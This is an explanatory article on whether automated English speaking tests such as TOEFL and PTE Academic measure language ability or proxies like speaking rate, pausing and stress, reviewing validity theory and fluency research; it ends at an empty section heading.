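# Do automated speaking tests score language ability, or speaking rate, pauses and stress?

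## What is a speaking test meant to measure, and how does software score it?

In automated speaking assessment, software scores recorded speech. Test companies use it in English exams whose results universities consider for admission and governments for visas. The candidate speaks into a microphone, usually with no examiner in the room, and receives a score some days later. To produce these scores, developers collect large numbers of answers that trained examiners have already scored, then fit a statistical model that predicts those scores from the sound and the words. The predictions agree well with examiners' scores. The reason they agree is harder to establish, because the features a computer measures most easily, such as speaking rate and pause length, tend to improve as people learn the language.

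The *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview* (2025), a guide to the English test run by the American non-profit ETS, contains a sample "high-level" response to an interview question about a city the speaker has visited. The answer, about Delhi, has six ums and uhs in about 75 words, and four breaks that the transcript marks with dots. Suppose someone edits a recording of such an answer to halve every silence, leaving the words, grammar, accent and ums unchanged. Should the edited version score higher?

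The faster version arguably deserves a higher score, because the scoring guide for this task associates a top score of 5 with a good conversational pace and natural pauses, and lists frequent or lengthy pauses under a 3. But there is also a case for scoring the two versions the same, or nearly the same. The speaker knows the same amount of English in both, and a listener learns the same facts about Delhi from each, only slightly sooner from the faster one.

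### The construct, and two ways to miss it

Testing specialists call the ability a test is designed to measure its construct. For a speaking test, the construct is roughly the ability to communicate by speaking a second language. A proxy is a measurable feature that correlates with the construct in ordinary data but can change without it. Speed is a plausible proxy because most people talk faster in a language as they get better at it, but a person can also hurry, or talk slowly because their family does.

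Test companies define the construct differently. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a combination of the ability to communicate in academic and everyday settings and a few foundational skills, such as hearing a sentence and repeating it accurately and fluently. ETS chose these skills because they predict overall proficiency well, so the test relies partly on proxies even before software scores it. Pearson, which runs the rival PTE Academic, scores oral fluency as a separate trait. Its *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* allows no hesitations at the top level and one at the next level down. By that standard, the Delhi answer could hardly score above 3 out of 5 for fluency, although ETS presents it as high-level work.

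Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, gave the field its usual terms for two faults in test scores. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. If two candidates communicate equally well but the one with the better microphone scores higher, the difference is construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation means that the test, or the scorer (the software that turns a recorded answer into a score), leaves out part of the construct. A scorer that didn't measure whether an answer makes sense would underrepresent the ability to communicate, even if its other measurements were exact. The two faults can easily occur together, because such a scorer must base its scores on whatever else it measures.

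The answer to the Delhi question depends on whether pausing is part of the ability the test is meant to measure. If it is, a scorer whose output stays the same after the edit underrepresents the construct, and if it isn't, a scorer whose output rises has added irrelevant variance.

### Which tests, and which tasks

The main English tests with automated speaking scores in 2026 are the TOEFL iBT, PTE Academic, Linguaskill and the Duolingo English Test. ETS launched a revised TOEFL in January 2026 and uses both software and human raters to score its spoken answers. Pearson sells a version of PTE Academic for UK visas, and candidates can have their scores sent to the Australian and New Zealand immigration authorities. Software alone scores PTE candidates' pronunciation and fluency.

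It is less clear how much of Linguaskill, Cambridge's test of everyday English, is now scored by software. Cambridge English's *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (2020) describes a hybrid in which an automatic marker and examiners share the work, and its *Can AI measure our English-speaking skills?* (2023) describes a mixed system with a person involved at all times. But according to Cambridge English's undated *Quality assurance for Linguaskill Speaking and Writing*, examiners mark the extended spoken answers. Duolingo also uses software to score speech, in a test that candidates take at home.

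The tasks are of three kinds, which differ greatly in how much freedom they give the speaker. In reading aloud, the candidate reads out a text, so the software has the expected words in advance. PTE Academic has six or seven of these tasks. In sentence repetition, the candidate hears a sentence once and repeats it. One TOEFL set, about a new employee at a zoo, runs from "We have a variety of wildlife" to a sentence of thirteen words, with 8 to 12 seconds for each reply. In open-answer tasks, the candidate chooses the words. The TOEFL interview has four questions with 45 seconds for each answer, and PTE candidates describe an image, retell a lecture or respond to a situation.

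A test made mostly of repetition gives little evidence of whether someone can develop a thought aloud. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, reading aloud makes up 9% of the average speaking score and repetition 16%, so about three quarters comes from open answers. On the TOEFL, by contrast, seven of the eleven speaking items are repetitions. Each is worth up to 5 points, so together they make up 35 of the 55 raw points available before ETS converts them to its reporting scale.

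Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, argue that the revised test as a whole has a substantially different construct from its predecessor, citing shorter texts, a narrower set of task types and more room for coaching. In effect, they argue that the test underrepresents the ability it is meant to measure. IELTS, a direct competitor, published their report, which is a reason to give its criticisms less weight, though the count of speaking items comes from ETS itself.

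### From recording to score

*Automated Speaking Assessment* (Zechner and Evanini, 2020), a book about the technology at ETS, divides a scoring system into speech recognition, features and models. Before speech recognition, the answer is recorded. A filtering model sets aside answers that the software cannot score reliably, such as those where the voice is too quiet, and people can handle those.

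Speech recognition then converts the sound into a transcript, with start and end times for each word. Mistakes at this stage affect the later ones. If the recogniser misidentifies a strongly accented word, the transcript may contain a grammatical error that the speaker never made.

The system computes measurements from the transcript and the timings. Manna and colleagues' examples for fluency are speaking rate, the length of uninterrupted runs of words, and the numbers of pauses and of hesitations. For intelligibility, they list correct pronunciation, natural rhythm and syllable stress. For interview answers, they add measures of vocabulary, grammar and organisation.

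The software's inputs for the TOEFL repetition task include the four fluency measures, although the task's scoring guide doesn't mention pace or pauses at any level and requires only an intelligible, exact repetition for a 5. ETS can defend this because its definition of the ability being tested includes fluent repetition. But the examiners whose scores the model predicts have no written instruction to reward speed on these items. If speed still helps predict their scores, that may be because people who repeat a sentence correctly also tend to repeat it quickly, which would make speed a proxy for accuracy. Pearson handles this problem by ignoring hesitations and pauses when it scores the content of a repeated sentence and counting them in a separate fluency score.

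In the last step, a model predicts the score. It is trained on many answers that examiners have already scored, and an algorithm adjusts it until its outputs come close to those scores. Pearson compares this to a trainee who sits in on an expert's interviews, hears after each one what score the expert gave and which characteristics led to it, and after several dozen gives similar scores. The comparison is helpful but overstates what the model is given, because training data normally contain the examiner's score without the reasons for it. The model can therefore use any feature that correlates with the score, whether or not the examiner paid attention to it.

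### The timing measures, worked through

Research on automated scoring often uses four measures of timing. Speech rate is the number of syllables (or words) per second of total time, including pauses. Articulation rate is the number per second of speaking time, excluding pauses. Mean length of run is the average number of syllables or words between silent pauses. The share of silence is total pause time divided by the length of the answer.

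A 20-second answer might contain 60 syllables and four internal pauses of 1.25 seconds each, or 5 seconds of silence in total. The speech rate is 60 ÷ 20 = 3.0 syllables a second. Speaking time is 15 seconds, so the articulation rate is 60 ÷ 15 = 4.0 syllables a second. The four pauses divide the answer into five runs, so the mean length of run is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 syllables. Silence makes up 5 ÷ 20 = 25% of the answer.

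Shortening the silences in a recording changes some of these figures but not others. The results also depend on how long a silence must last before the software counts it as a pause. The last column below assumes a minimum of a quarter of a second.

| Measure | Original answer | Every silence halved | Every silence cut to 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 20 s | 17.5 s | 15.8 s |
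| Speech rate (syllables per second) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean length of run (syllables) | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Silence | 25% | 14% | 0% |

The speech itself is the same in all three columns. Halving the silences raises the speech rate but doesn't change the length of runs or the number of pauses, so it would change only one of the four fluency measures that ETS gives as examples. The harsher edit shortens every silence to below the minimum, so the software treats the whole answer as a single run of 60 syllables. It also counts the remaining silence as speaking time, which slightly lowers the articulation rate. Two scorers that both "use fluency" could therefore respond quite differently to the same edited recording.

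### Three designs

A feature-based scorer combines named measurements in a simple statistical model, often a weighted sum. Xi, Higgins and colleagues built an early one for TOEFL practice tests, described in *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0* (2008). This design is attractive because anyone who knows the weights can calculate by hand how an edit would change the score. Suppose each extra syllable per second added half a point. Halving the silences in the worked example raises speech rate by 0.43 syllables per second, so the predicted score would rise by about 0.2 points if no other measurement changed. However, outsiders rarely know the weights. Manna and colleagues name the kinds of measurement in the current TOEFL scorer but not their weights, and Pearson treats its scoring algorithms as proprietary and shares them with no third party.

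A neural scorer predicts examiners' scores directly from the audio or a transcript, without named measurements such as speech rate. Developers usually take a network already trained on a large amount of speech or text and train it further on scored answers. A network that receives audio can still use the recording's duration and silences if they help it predict the score. A network that receives only a plain transcript must give both versions of the Delhi answer the same score, as long as the recogniser returns the same words for both.

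A speech language model is a general-purpose language model that accepts audio. The user gives it a recording and written instructions, perhaps the examiners' own scoring guide, and it returns a score, often with a paragraph of reasons. It can do this without training on examiners' scores for that test, in which case it can't have learned from those scores to use a proxy for language ability, such as speaking rate. It is still unclear what the model bases its rating on, and its stated reasons can't settle this because they are output from the same model.

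### What agreement with examiners supports

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. An *r* of 1 means a perfect straight-line match, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Correlation does not show why the scores move together.

For the revised TOEFL, two raters scored a random sample of 1,521 spoken answers. Manna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the software's scores and the raters' average, and of 0.96 between the two raters. The first figure is high by most standards, and its square shows that the software's scores account for 79% of the variance in the raters' average. Inconsistency between the raters explains little of the rest. When two raters correlate at 0.96, the reliability of their average is 2 × 0.96 ÷ 1.96, or 0.98. A scorer that captured exactly what the raters have in common could therefore correlate with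 their average at about 0.99, the square root of that reliability. Most of the gap must come from the software, either because its scores contain random error or because it responds to things that the raters did not reward.

Pearson lets the computer mark tests only once its marks correlate highly with human ones, according to the company's *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?*. Pearson's *Explaining computerized English testing in plain English* (2020) says the comparison uses answers that were not in the training data. Testing on new answers is sound practice. It rules out a scorer that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a proxy for language ability, because new answers from ordinary candidates contain the same proxy.

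The standard framework for judging such evidence comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) holds that validation applies to a proposed interpretation or use of scores, not to the test itself. Whoever proposes an interpretation or use should write out the inferences that lead from a candidate's answers to the conclusion, then test the assumptions behind each. The TOEFL programme uses a chain of six such inferences.

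| Inference | Claim about a speaking score | Does a high human–machine correlation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The tasks call for the English that study and daily life require | No |
| Evaluation | The score reflects the abilities on show in the recorded answers | Yes, so far as examiners' scores do |
| Generalisation | Other raters and other versions of the test would give much the same result | In part |
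| Explanation | Scores differ because speaking ability differs | No |
| Extrapolation | The score indicates how well the person speaks outside the test | Only at second hand, through the examiners |
| Utilisation | The score is useful for decisions such as admission | No |

Manna and colleagues place the similarity of automated and human scores under evaluation. Other versions of the framework group the evidence slightly differently. For example, a table in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulation-based assessment, puts agreement between raters under generalisation. Neither version treats such agreement as evidence of what a score measures. Work on the revised TOEFL before its launch dealt mainly with domain definition and evaluation, and ETS planned to investigate explanation and extrapolation afterwards.

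*Connecting TOEFL Speaking to Speaking at University* (Isbell and Crowther, 2026) has since provided evidence on extrapolation. In the study, 149 international students at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa completed the new speaking tasks. They also did two laboratory tasks face to face with a researcher, describing a graph and answering questions about a lecture, and some submitted a recording from their coursework. Experienced teachers rated how effectively the students communicated. TOEFL task scores correlated with those ratings at 0.83 to 0.85 for the laboratory tasks and 0.65 to 0.69 for the 65 coursework recordings. Sentence repetition correlated with the ratings about as strongly as the interview did, which counts against the complaint that repetition is too narrow to be informative.

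This evidence neither strengthens nor weakens the explanation link. In the same study, fluency and accuracy carried over most strongly from test to non-test speech. Someone who pauses a lot in the TOEFL interview also pauses a lot in a seminar, and the teachers may have lowered their ratings for it too. A scorer that responded to little besides pausing could therefore correlate well with the teachers' ratings, as could one that responded to everything a good examiner notices. The two scorers are hard to tell apart on ordinary recordings because pausing and ability vary together.

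The edited Delhi recording separates pausing from ability because only the pausing changes. A scorer's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the answer stays the same. Reliance becomes a shortcut when it exceeds what the construct justifies. For silences, the justified amount depends on how much pausing has to do with speaking a language well.

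## Are speaking rate and pausing part of speaking ability?

A speaker may pause because they can't find a word or because they are deciding what to say next, and some people pause for a long time in any language. The length of a pause doesn't show its cause. How much pauses should affect a score depends on how often they come from a weak command of the language, and on whether they make a speaker harder to follow, whatever their cause.

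### Three senses of fluency

In everyday use, a fluent speaker is a good one. Lennon (1990) separated this broad sense from a narrow one, the fluidity of speech, according to the review *Assessment of second language fluency*. The psychologist Norman Segalowitz later distinguished three kinds of fluency in *Cognitive Bases of Second Language Fluency* (2010), and much of the research since then uses his distinction. Cognitive fluency is how efficiently a speaker turns thoughts into speech. Utterance fluency consists of the measurable features of the recording, such as speed, pauses, repetitions and self-corrections. Perceived fluency is what listeners infer about the speaker's cognitive fluency from the way they sound.

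Software measures utterance fluency. Examiners' scores partly reflect perceived fluency, so a model trained on those scores learns to predict it. Cognitive fluency has the strongest case for being part of speaking ability, but nobody can observe it directly.

The case for scoring speed and pauses is that they reveal cognitive fluency, or how efficiently a speaker plans and assembles speech. Segalowitz bases this idea on psycholinguist Willem Levelt's model of speech production. In the model, a speaker decides on a message, finds words and builds a sentence for it, then pronounces the result. These stages overlap, so people start pronouncing a sentence while still assembling the rest. A practised speaker finds words and endings without much attention and has the next part ready in time. A learner assembles sentences more slowly, and has to slow down or stop when the next part isn't ready.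 If this is right, two learners who know the same words on a written test can still differ in speaking ability, because only one of them can find the words quickly enough to use them in speech.

The model also implies that where a speaker pauses matters. Suppose a speaker says "The market was very", stops, and adds "crowded". The speaker probably paused mid-clause because they had trouble finding the word. If the speaker instead says "The market was very crowded", stops, and adds "We left after an hour", the pause falls at a clause boundary. The speaker has finished one thought and may be planning the next, as native speakers do.

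### When raters have instructions to listen for pauses

A simple check on this theory is whether people with higher speaking scores talk faster and pause less. Ginther and colleagues tried it in *Conceptual and Empirical Relationships Between Temporal Measures of Fluency and Oral English Proficiency* (2010), using 150 candidates for an English test at Purdue University. Scores correlated at 0.61 with articulation rate and 0.72 with mean length of run, but only −0.34 with mean pause duration, as summarised by Handley and Wang (2023), in *What Do the Measures of Utterance Fluency Employed in Automatic Speech Evaluation*. (A minus sign here means that longer pauses go with lower scores.)

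However, the Purdue scoring guide mentions features of fluency. In *Linguistic skills and speaking fluency in a second language* (2013), Nivja de Jong and colleagues point out that such evidence can be circular, because raters who are told to attend to speech rate and pausing will probably give ratings that reflect them. The correlation then shows that the raters followed their instructions, but not whether the guide should have mentioned pauses. Ginther and colleagues also suggested that raters may have favoured fast speakers regardless of the rest of the performance, according to Gomez-Cayapu's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Influence of Utterance Fluency Across Assessed Speaking Profiles* (2023).

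The same objection applies to automated tests. ETS's scoring guide for the TOEFL interview mentions pace and pauses, so software and human raters may give an answer similar scores partly because both respond to those features.

An extreme example is *What makes speech sound fluent?* (Bosker, Pinget and colleagues, 2013), in which untrained listeners rated the fluency of people speaking Dutch as a second language. The listeners were told to concentrate on timing, and measures of pauses, speed and repairs accounted for 84% of the variance in their ratings. This is useful for understanding what people hear as fluent, but it can't show that fluent speakers are better communicators.

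*The Relationship Between Utterance and Perceived Fluency* (Suzuki, Kormos and Uchihara, 2021) gathered 263 correlations between measures of speech and listeners' ratings of fluency from 22 studies, and pooled those from monologues. In dialogues the average correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Later papers sometimes cite the pooled results as evidence about language proficiency, although the listeners rated only fluency. *Diving Deep Into the Relationship Between Speech Fluency and Second Language Proficiency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies, does examine proficiency and reports weaker relationships throughout.

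| Timing feature | Correlation with rated fluency | Correlation with proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Pausing | −0.59 for frequency, −0.46 for duration | −0.33 |
| Repetitions and self-corrections | −0.20 | −0.11 |

In the table, speed is almost as strongly related to proficiency as to perceived fluency, but pausing is much less strongly related to proficiency. The comparison is rough because the proficiency figure for pausing combines different ways of measuring it, but it suggests that pauses affect how fluent a speaker sounds more than they indicate command of the language.

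The pooled results only partly support the circularity objection. If instructions were producing the correlations, raters who received a definition of fluency should have followed timing more closely than raters who received none. Suzuki and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.51 when raters received a researcher's definition and 0.57 when they received none, a difference that could be due to chance. The average was higher, 0.67, when raters used detailed scoring guides developed from research. People therefore seem to associate fluency with speed and few pauses even when nobody tells them to. But all these raters were asked about fluency, and the word itself may have directed their attention to timing.

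Rated fluency does correlate strongly with comprehensibility, or how easy listeners find a speaker to understand, which is closer to communication. *The relationships among L2 fluency, intelligibility, comprehensibility, and accentedness* (Chau and Huensch, 2025) pooled 49 reports and found a correlation of 0.82. When the same listeners give both ratings, though, a good impression on one can raise the other.

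### Does the message get across?

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking untrained listeners how well a speaker gets the message across, regardless of errors, instead of asking about fluency. This measure is called functional adequacy. They can also test the speaker's knowledge of the language separately, in tasks that don't involve giving a talk. If timing correlates with both measures, the wording of a scoring guide can't be the reason.

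de Jong, Steinel and colleagues (2012), in *Facets of Speaking Proficiency*, used this design with 181 learners and 54 native speakers of Dutch. Judges rated their functional adequacy on eight speaking tasks. Other tasks covered vocabulary, grammar, pronunciation, and the speed of naming pictures and building sentences. Together these skills explained 76% of the variance in adequacy. The only measures that didn't matter came from a task in which people see a picture, prepare its name and wait before saying it, which mostly tests how quickly they can move their mouths. Physical quickness at speaking, in other words, did not make people better communicators.

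In the 2013 study from the same project, researchers tested how far these skills explain timing in 179 learners. The skills explained 50% of the variance in mean syllable duration (the inverse of articulation rate), 22% in the number of silent pauses, and only 5% in mean pause duration. Learners with larger vocabularies, quicker sentence-building and better pronunciation produced shorter syllables.

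Handley and Wang ran a similar study in English, with automated scoring in mind. Their 60 participants were Chinese master's students at B1 to B2, the middle levels of the six-level European scale from A1 to C2. Each prepared for two minutes and then had two minutes to talk about a holiday or a journey, as in the second part of the IELTS speaking test. Software measured speed and pauses in the first minute, and the researchers marked by hand where the pauses fell and what the speakers repeated. Eight native English speakers, all students without rater training, judged functional adequacy on a scale from 0 to 7. Four of them rated each talk, and their average was fairly reliable, at 0.85.

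The students also completed tasks measuring six aspects of knowledge and processing. Written tests covered how many words they knew, how well they knew common ones, and word order. In timed tasks they named pictures, put verbs into the right form, and turned sets of phrases into statements, questions or negatives.

| Timing or repair measure | Correlation with functional adequacy | Variance explained by knowledge and processing |
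|---|---|---|
| Articulation rate | 0.49 | 32% |
| Mid-clause pause frequency | −0.49 | 10% |
| Mid-clause pause duration | −0.20 | 21% |
| End-clause pause frequency | 0.05 | 6% |
| End-clause pause duration | 0.08 | 22% |
| Repetition frequency | −0.51 | 15% |

The six timing and repair measures together explained 60% of the variance in adequacy. When Handley and Wang held the other measures constant, only articulation rate, mid-clause pause frequency and repetition had a clear effect. One more syllable per second was associated with a gain of 0.93 of a point on the adequacy scale, one more mid-clause pause per 100 syllables with a loss of 0.13, and one more repetition with a loss of 0.14. Speakers usually differ by only a fraction of a syllable per second but by several pauses. For a typical difference between speakers (one standard deviation), the three effects are therefore about the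 same size, at 0.47 of a point for articulation rate, 0.54 for mid-clause pauses and 0.43 for repetitions.

The number and length of pauses between clauses made no detectable difference. This is the study's most useful result for automated scoring because it supports the prediction that the location of a pause matters. Suzuki and colleagues found a similar pattern for rated fluency, which correlated at −0.72 with pauses inside clauses and −0.48 with pauses between them, although only a handful of studies had separated the two. Yet Handley and Wang's table of candidate measures for PTE Academic, TOEFL and a Cambridge scorer, taken from publications between 2009 and 2015, includes no pause measure that accounts for location.

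Of the six knowledge and processing skills, vocabulary size was the only one that clearly predicted adequacy and the only one that clearly predicted articulation rate. From this, Handley and Wang conclude that articulation rate is the best single stand-in for adequacy. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the Dutch results, but one shared predictor among 60 people is weak evidence for it.

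The small percentages need even more caution. In a sample of 60, six irrelevant measures would explain about 10% of the variance by chance (6 ÷ 59). The 10% for mid-clause pause frequency and the 6% for end-clause pause frequency are therefore no more than we would expect if the skills were unrelated to either. Adjusting for chance also lowers the other figures, from 32% to about 24% for articulation rate, and from 60% to about 55% for the variance in adequacy explained by timing and repairs.

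In theory, learners pause mid-clause when they can't find a word or finish a structure, and listeners judged learners who did this more often to be less adequate. But none of the skills measured predicted how often learners paused this way. This may be partly because the grammar test had a reliability of only about 0.5 and the sample was limited to B1 and B2, which left little variation to explain. Handley and Wang also cite Kahng (2020), in which learners with larger vocabularies and faster sentence-building did pause less often within clauses. So the theory may well be right, but this study doesn't confirm it.

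Learners who were slower at transforming sentences paused for longer inside clauses, as the theory predicts. Unexpectedly, learners who named pictures faster paused for longer at the ends of clauses. (The paper's abstract has these two findings the wrong way round.) Learners with larger vocabularies or better grammar scores also tended to pause for longer at the ends of clauses. Perhaps more capable speakers use these pauses to plan. Whatever the reason, a scorer that deducted points for every second of silence would penalise some pauses that tend to accompany better knowledge of English.

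Timing explains much of adequacy even though knowledge and processing explain little of timing. Timing might reflect parts of language ability that the six tests missed, such as pronunciation. Or it might affect listeners directly, so that smooth speakers seem to communicate better even if they know no more English. Experiments that alter recordings can separate these explanations, but correlations can't.

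If listeners were responding to smoothness itself, people could reasonably disagree about whether a test should score it. Smoothness that doesn't come from language ability is irrelevant if the test is meant to measure what the speaker can do with the language, but if it is meant to measure success in communicating, a delivery that loses listeners is a weakness, whatever its source. An admissions officer might well prefer to measure success in communicating. But such a test would also give lower scores to native speakers who pause a lot, and few people would say that they speak English badly.

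### Habits carried over from the first language

Native speakers differ in how fast they talk and how often they pause, and they carry these habits into other languages. Derwing and colleagues (2009) recorded 32 Mandarin and Slavic speakers doing the same task in their first language and in English, and found that speech rate and pausing in one language correlated with those in the other. Handley and Wang list eight studies that link first- and second-language fluency, including one by Bradlow and colleagues (2017), and suggest speaking style as one reason their tests explained so little.

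The most detailed of these for scoring purposes is *Second language fluency*, by de Jong, Groenhout and colleagues (2015). They recorded 51 people, 27 native speakers of English and 24 of Turkish, doing eight tasks in their first language and eight similar tasks in Dutch. They calculated how much of the variation in each Dutch measure they could predict from the same measure in the first language, allowing for average differences between English and Turkish.

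First-language behaviour predicted 21% of the variance in syllable duration in Dutch, compared with 44% for the number of silent pauses, 53% for ums and uhs, and 57% for the length of pauses between utterances. People's pausing in Dutch therefore depended heavily on how they spoke their first language, and their speed depended mostly on other factors.

The researchers also tried to remove the habit from the measurement. They predicted each person's Dutch value from their first-language value, then subtracted the prediction from the observed Dutch value. Suppose people who pause 20 times a minute in their first language average 30 in Dutch, and people who pause 30 times average 37. Ana pauses 20 times a minute in her first language and 34 in Dutch, so her corrected score is 4, meaning 4 more pauses than predicted. Tomas pauses 30 times in his first language and 36 in Dutch, so his corrected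 score is −1. Tomas looks slightly less fluent than Ana on the raw Dutch counts, but after correction Ana has more trouble specific to Dutch.

If the correction removes only speaking habits unrelated to language ability, the corrected measures should reflect that ability better than the uncorrected ones. The researchers tested this with scores on a 116-item Dutch vocabulary test, which earlier work had shown to be a good indicator of speaking proficiency.

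| Dutch measure | Variance in vocabulary explained before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Syllable duration | 30% | 41% |
| Number of silent pauses | 17% | 16% |
| Number of ums and uhs | 9% | 12% |
| Number of repetitions | 13% | 12% |
| Number of self-corrections | 10% | 11% |
| Pause length within utterances | 1% | 3% |
| Pause length between utterances | 2% | 0% |

Only syllable duration improved significantly. This is surprising because the pause measures contained more first-language habit to remove. If first-language pausing were pure noise, removing it should have raised the figure for silent pauses from 17% to about 30% (17 ÷ 0.56). The figure hardly moved because people who paused often in their first language also tended to know slightly fewer Dutch words. This relationship accounted for only 3% of the variance in vocabulary and, with 51 people, could be chance,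 but it was enough to cancel the benefit of the correction. So "speaking style" may not be wholly separate from whatever helps people learn a language, but finding out would take a larger sample.

Pause length had no detectable relationship with vocabulary before or after correction. The researchers therefore recommend that automated tests give pause duration a modest role and syllable duration, preferably corrected, a larger one. Pearson's language-testing business partly funded the work.

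Correcting scores in a real test would be difficult. Candidates would also have to record answers in their first language, and they could deliberately pause more in that recording to improve their corrected score. The test would also need separate baselines for many languages. In de Jong and colleagues' data, syllables averaged 189 milliseconds in Turkish and 215 in English, although the Turkish and English speakers spoke Dutch at similar speeds. Reynolds Cavallieri, Wigglesworth and Maxwell warn in *Second Language Fluency* that differences in syllable structure and other features of sound make it problematic to compare timing across languages.

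The link between the two languages is not constant either. Handley et al. followed learners over time and found that it weakened for articulation rate and length of run, but not significantly for pause duration. In the doctoral thesis *The multidimensionality of second language oral fluency*, Suzuki (2021) found that the link was weaker in learners who knew more of the second language but stronger in those who processed it faster. A formula that suits intermediate learners might therefore be wrong for advanced ones.

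There is also an objection in principle to correction in university admission and visa tests, which compare candidates with a fixed standard. Correction would give each candidate a personal standard, and De Jong and colleagues think this makes no sense for such tests. They accept that leaving syllable duration uncorrected means judging people partly on a style unrelated to their proficiency, and they leave open whether this is fair. Examiners might already make some allowance for style, but the researchers doubt that listeners can tell whether a pause comes from habit or difficulty.

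### Which timing cues have the best support?

The ranking below is based mostly on evidence from functional adequacy and separate language tests, because the circularity objection affects fluency ratings. The top two places are fairly secure, but the order of the rest is a matter of judgement because it depends on a few small studies with different speakers and languages.

| Rank | Timing cue | Main support | Main doubt |
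|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Articulation rate | Goes with adequacy, vocabulary and quick sentence-building | Speed levels off at about B2 or C1 |
| 2 | Frequency of mid-clause pauses | Predicts adequacy about as well as speed does | Uncertain link with separately tested skills |
| 3 | Repetitions | Strong link with adequacy in one study | Repairs have only a weak link with proficiency across studies |
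| 4 | Ums and uhs | Small link with vocabulary | More than half predictable from the first language |
| 5 | Duration of mid-clause pauses | Longer in learners who build sentences slowly | No clear link with adequacy |
| 6 | Pauses between clauses | Little beyond ratings of fluency | Longer ones went with faster word-finding |

Even articulation rate deserves credit only up to a point. Gomez-Cayapu, drawing on a review by Tavakoli and Wright (2020), notes that learners' speed stops rising with proficiency at around B2 or C1. A scorer that gave more points for speed beyond that level would reward test takers for hurrying or habitually speaking fast.

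Pearson's rule that top-level fluency allows no hesitations looks hard to justify on this evidence, at least for ums and uhs. How often a person says them depends heavily on how that person talks in any language, and listeners barely object to them. In the studies that Suzuki and colleagues pooled, ums and uhs correlated with rated fluency at only −0.24, compared with −0.57 for silent pauses.

The table omits speech rate and mean length of run because each combines several cues. They had the highest correlations with rated fluency in the same meta-analysis, 0.76 and 0.72, so they are attractive to anyone building a scorer. But both treat a pause between clauses the same as an equally long one in the middle of a phrase.

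Halving the length of the silences in the Delhi answer would change none of the cues that predicted adequacy in Handley and Wang's study, unless some mid-clause pauses became too short to count as pauses. So there is little reason to expect the edited version to score much higher.

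## Do word stress and rhythm show how well a speaker is understood?

Besides pace, ETS measures natural rhythm and syllable stress in TOEFL answers, and it lists both under intelligibility. Stress can determine whether a listener recognises a word. Benrabah (1997) reported that British listeners transcribing English words from Indian, Nigerian and Algerian speakers wrote "absent" for "UPset" and "country" for "seCONdary" (capitals mark the stressed syllable). Ghosh and Levis (2021), in *Vowel Quality and Direction of Stress Shift in a Predictive Model*, cite these cases but found that many other stress errors don't stop listeners from recognising the word. A scorer that counts every unexpected stress pattern as an error may therefore be measuring accent.

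### Stress and rhythm in English

Word stress is the extra prominence of one syllable in a word, as in "PHOtograph", "eLECtrical" and "questionNAIRE". A stressed syllable is usually longer, louder and higher in pitch than its neighbours. It also has a full vowel, whereas many unstressed syllables have schwa, the weak vowel at the start of "about". When the stress moves, the vowels often change. The first vowel of "PHOtograph" is "oh", but in "phoTOgrapher" it is schwa. Polish speakers almost always stress the second-last syllable and Hungarian speakers the first, but English speakers have to know the pattern of each word or the rule for its ending.

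Sentence stress gives one word more prominence than the rest. In "I ordered the soup", a speaker can stress "soup" to make clear what they ordered, or "I" to make clear who ordered it. Rhythm is the pattern of strong and weak syllables over time. In "The CAT has EATen the FISH", most British and American speakers hurry through the weak syllables, while many speakers in Singapore, India and Nigeria make the syllables more even in length.

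### How software measures them

The software looks up each word of the transcript in a pronunciation dictionary to get the expected sounds, then finds where each sound begins and ends in the recording, a step called forced alignment. In *Improved Pronunciation Features for Construct-driven Assessment of Non-native Spontaneous Speech*, Chen, Zechner and Xi (2009) used two acoustic models at ETS for free speech. One, adapted to non-native speech, recognised the words, and the other served as a reference for aligning and judging the sounds.

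Software can then compare the syllables within each word. Ferrer, Bratt and colleagues (2015), in *Classification of Lexical Stress Using Spectral and Prosodic Features*, describe a system they built to do this in language-learning software. It measures each vowel's loudness, pitch, length and spectrum. The spectrum is the spread of energy across frequencies, which differs from vowel to vowel. A statistical model then labels the syllable as unstressed or as having primary or secondary stress. The system was trained on speech from native English-speaking children, and had an error rate of about 11% on such children and 20% on Japanese children speaking English. If every error counted as a misplaced stress, a Japanese child with perfect stress would appear only 80% accurate. Newer systems for adults may do better.

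Another method measures the distance between stressed syllables. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025) reports that ETS's SpeechRater gives higher scores when these distances are shorter and more uniform. Suppose a speaker stresses a syllable every 0.6 seconds. If every stress falls one syllable too late, and the syllables are equally long, the distances are still 0.6 seconds, so the measure doesn't detect the errors. But if the same person talks 20% faster, the distances shrink to 0.5 seconds, so a measure in seconds partly duplicates speech rate.

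A simple measure of rhythm is the standard deviation of syllable length, or how far syllables typically differ from their average length. Syllables that alternate between 100 and 300 milliseconds have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, while syllables that all last 200 milliseconds have a standard deviation of 0. This measure also depends on speed. If the speaker in the first example made every syllable 50% longer, the standard deviation would rise to 150 milliseconds. Dividing the standard deviation by the average syllable length removes this effect.

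Mistakes can enter at each step:

- If the recogniser writes "country" for "seCONdary", the software checks the sounds against "country". They may fit well, so the stress error vanishes and a strange choice of word takes its place.
- If the aligner puts a boundary 40 milliseconds too late, syllables of 180 and 220 milliseconds become 220 and 180, and the wrong one looks longer.
- A dictionary with only American pronunciations would fault a British speaker for saying "GArage". Ghosh and Levis cite a count by Berg (1999) in which about 930 words, or 1.7% of those with several syllables, have different stress in the two varieties.

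### Understood, easy to understand, or native-sounding

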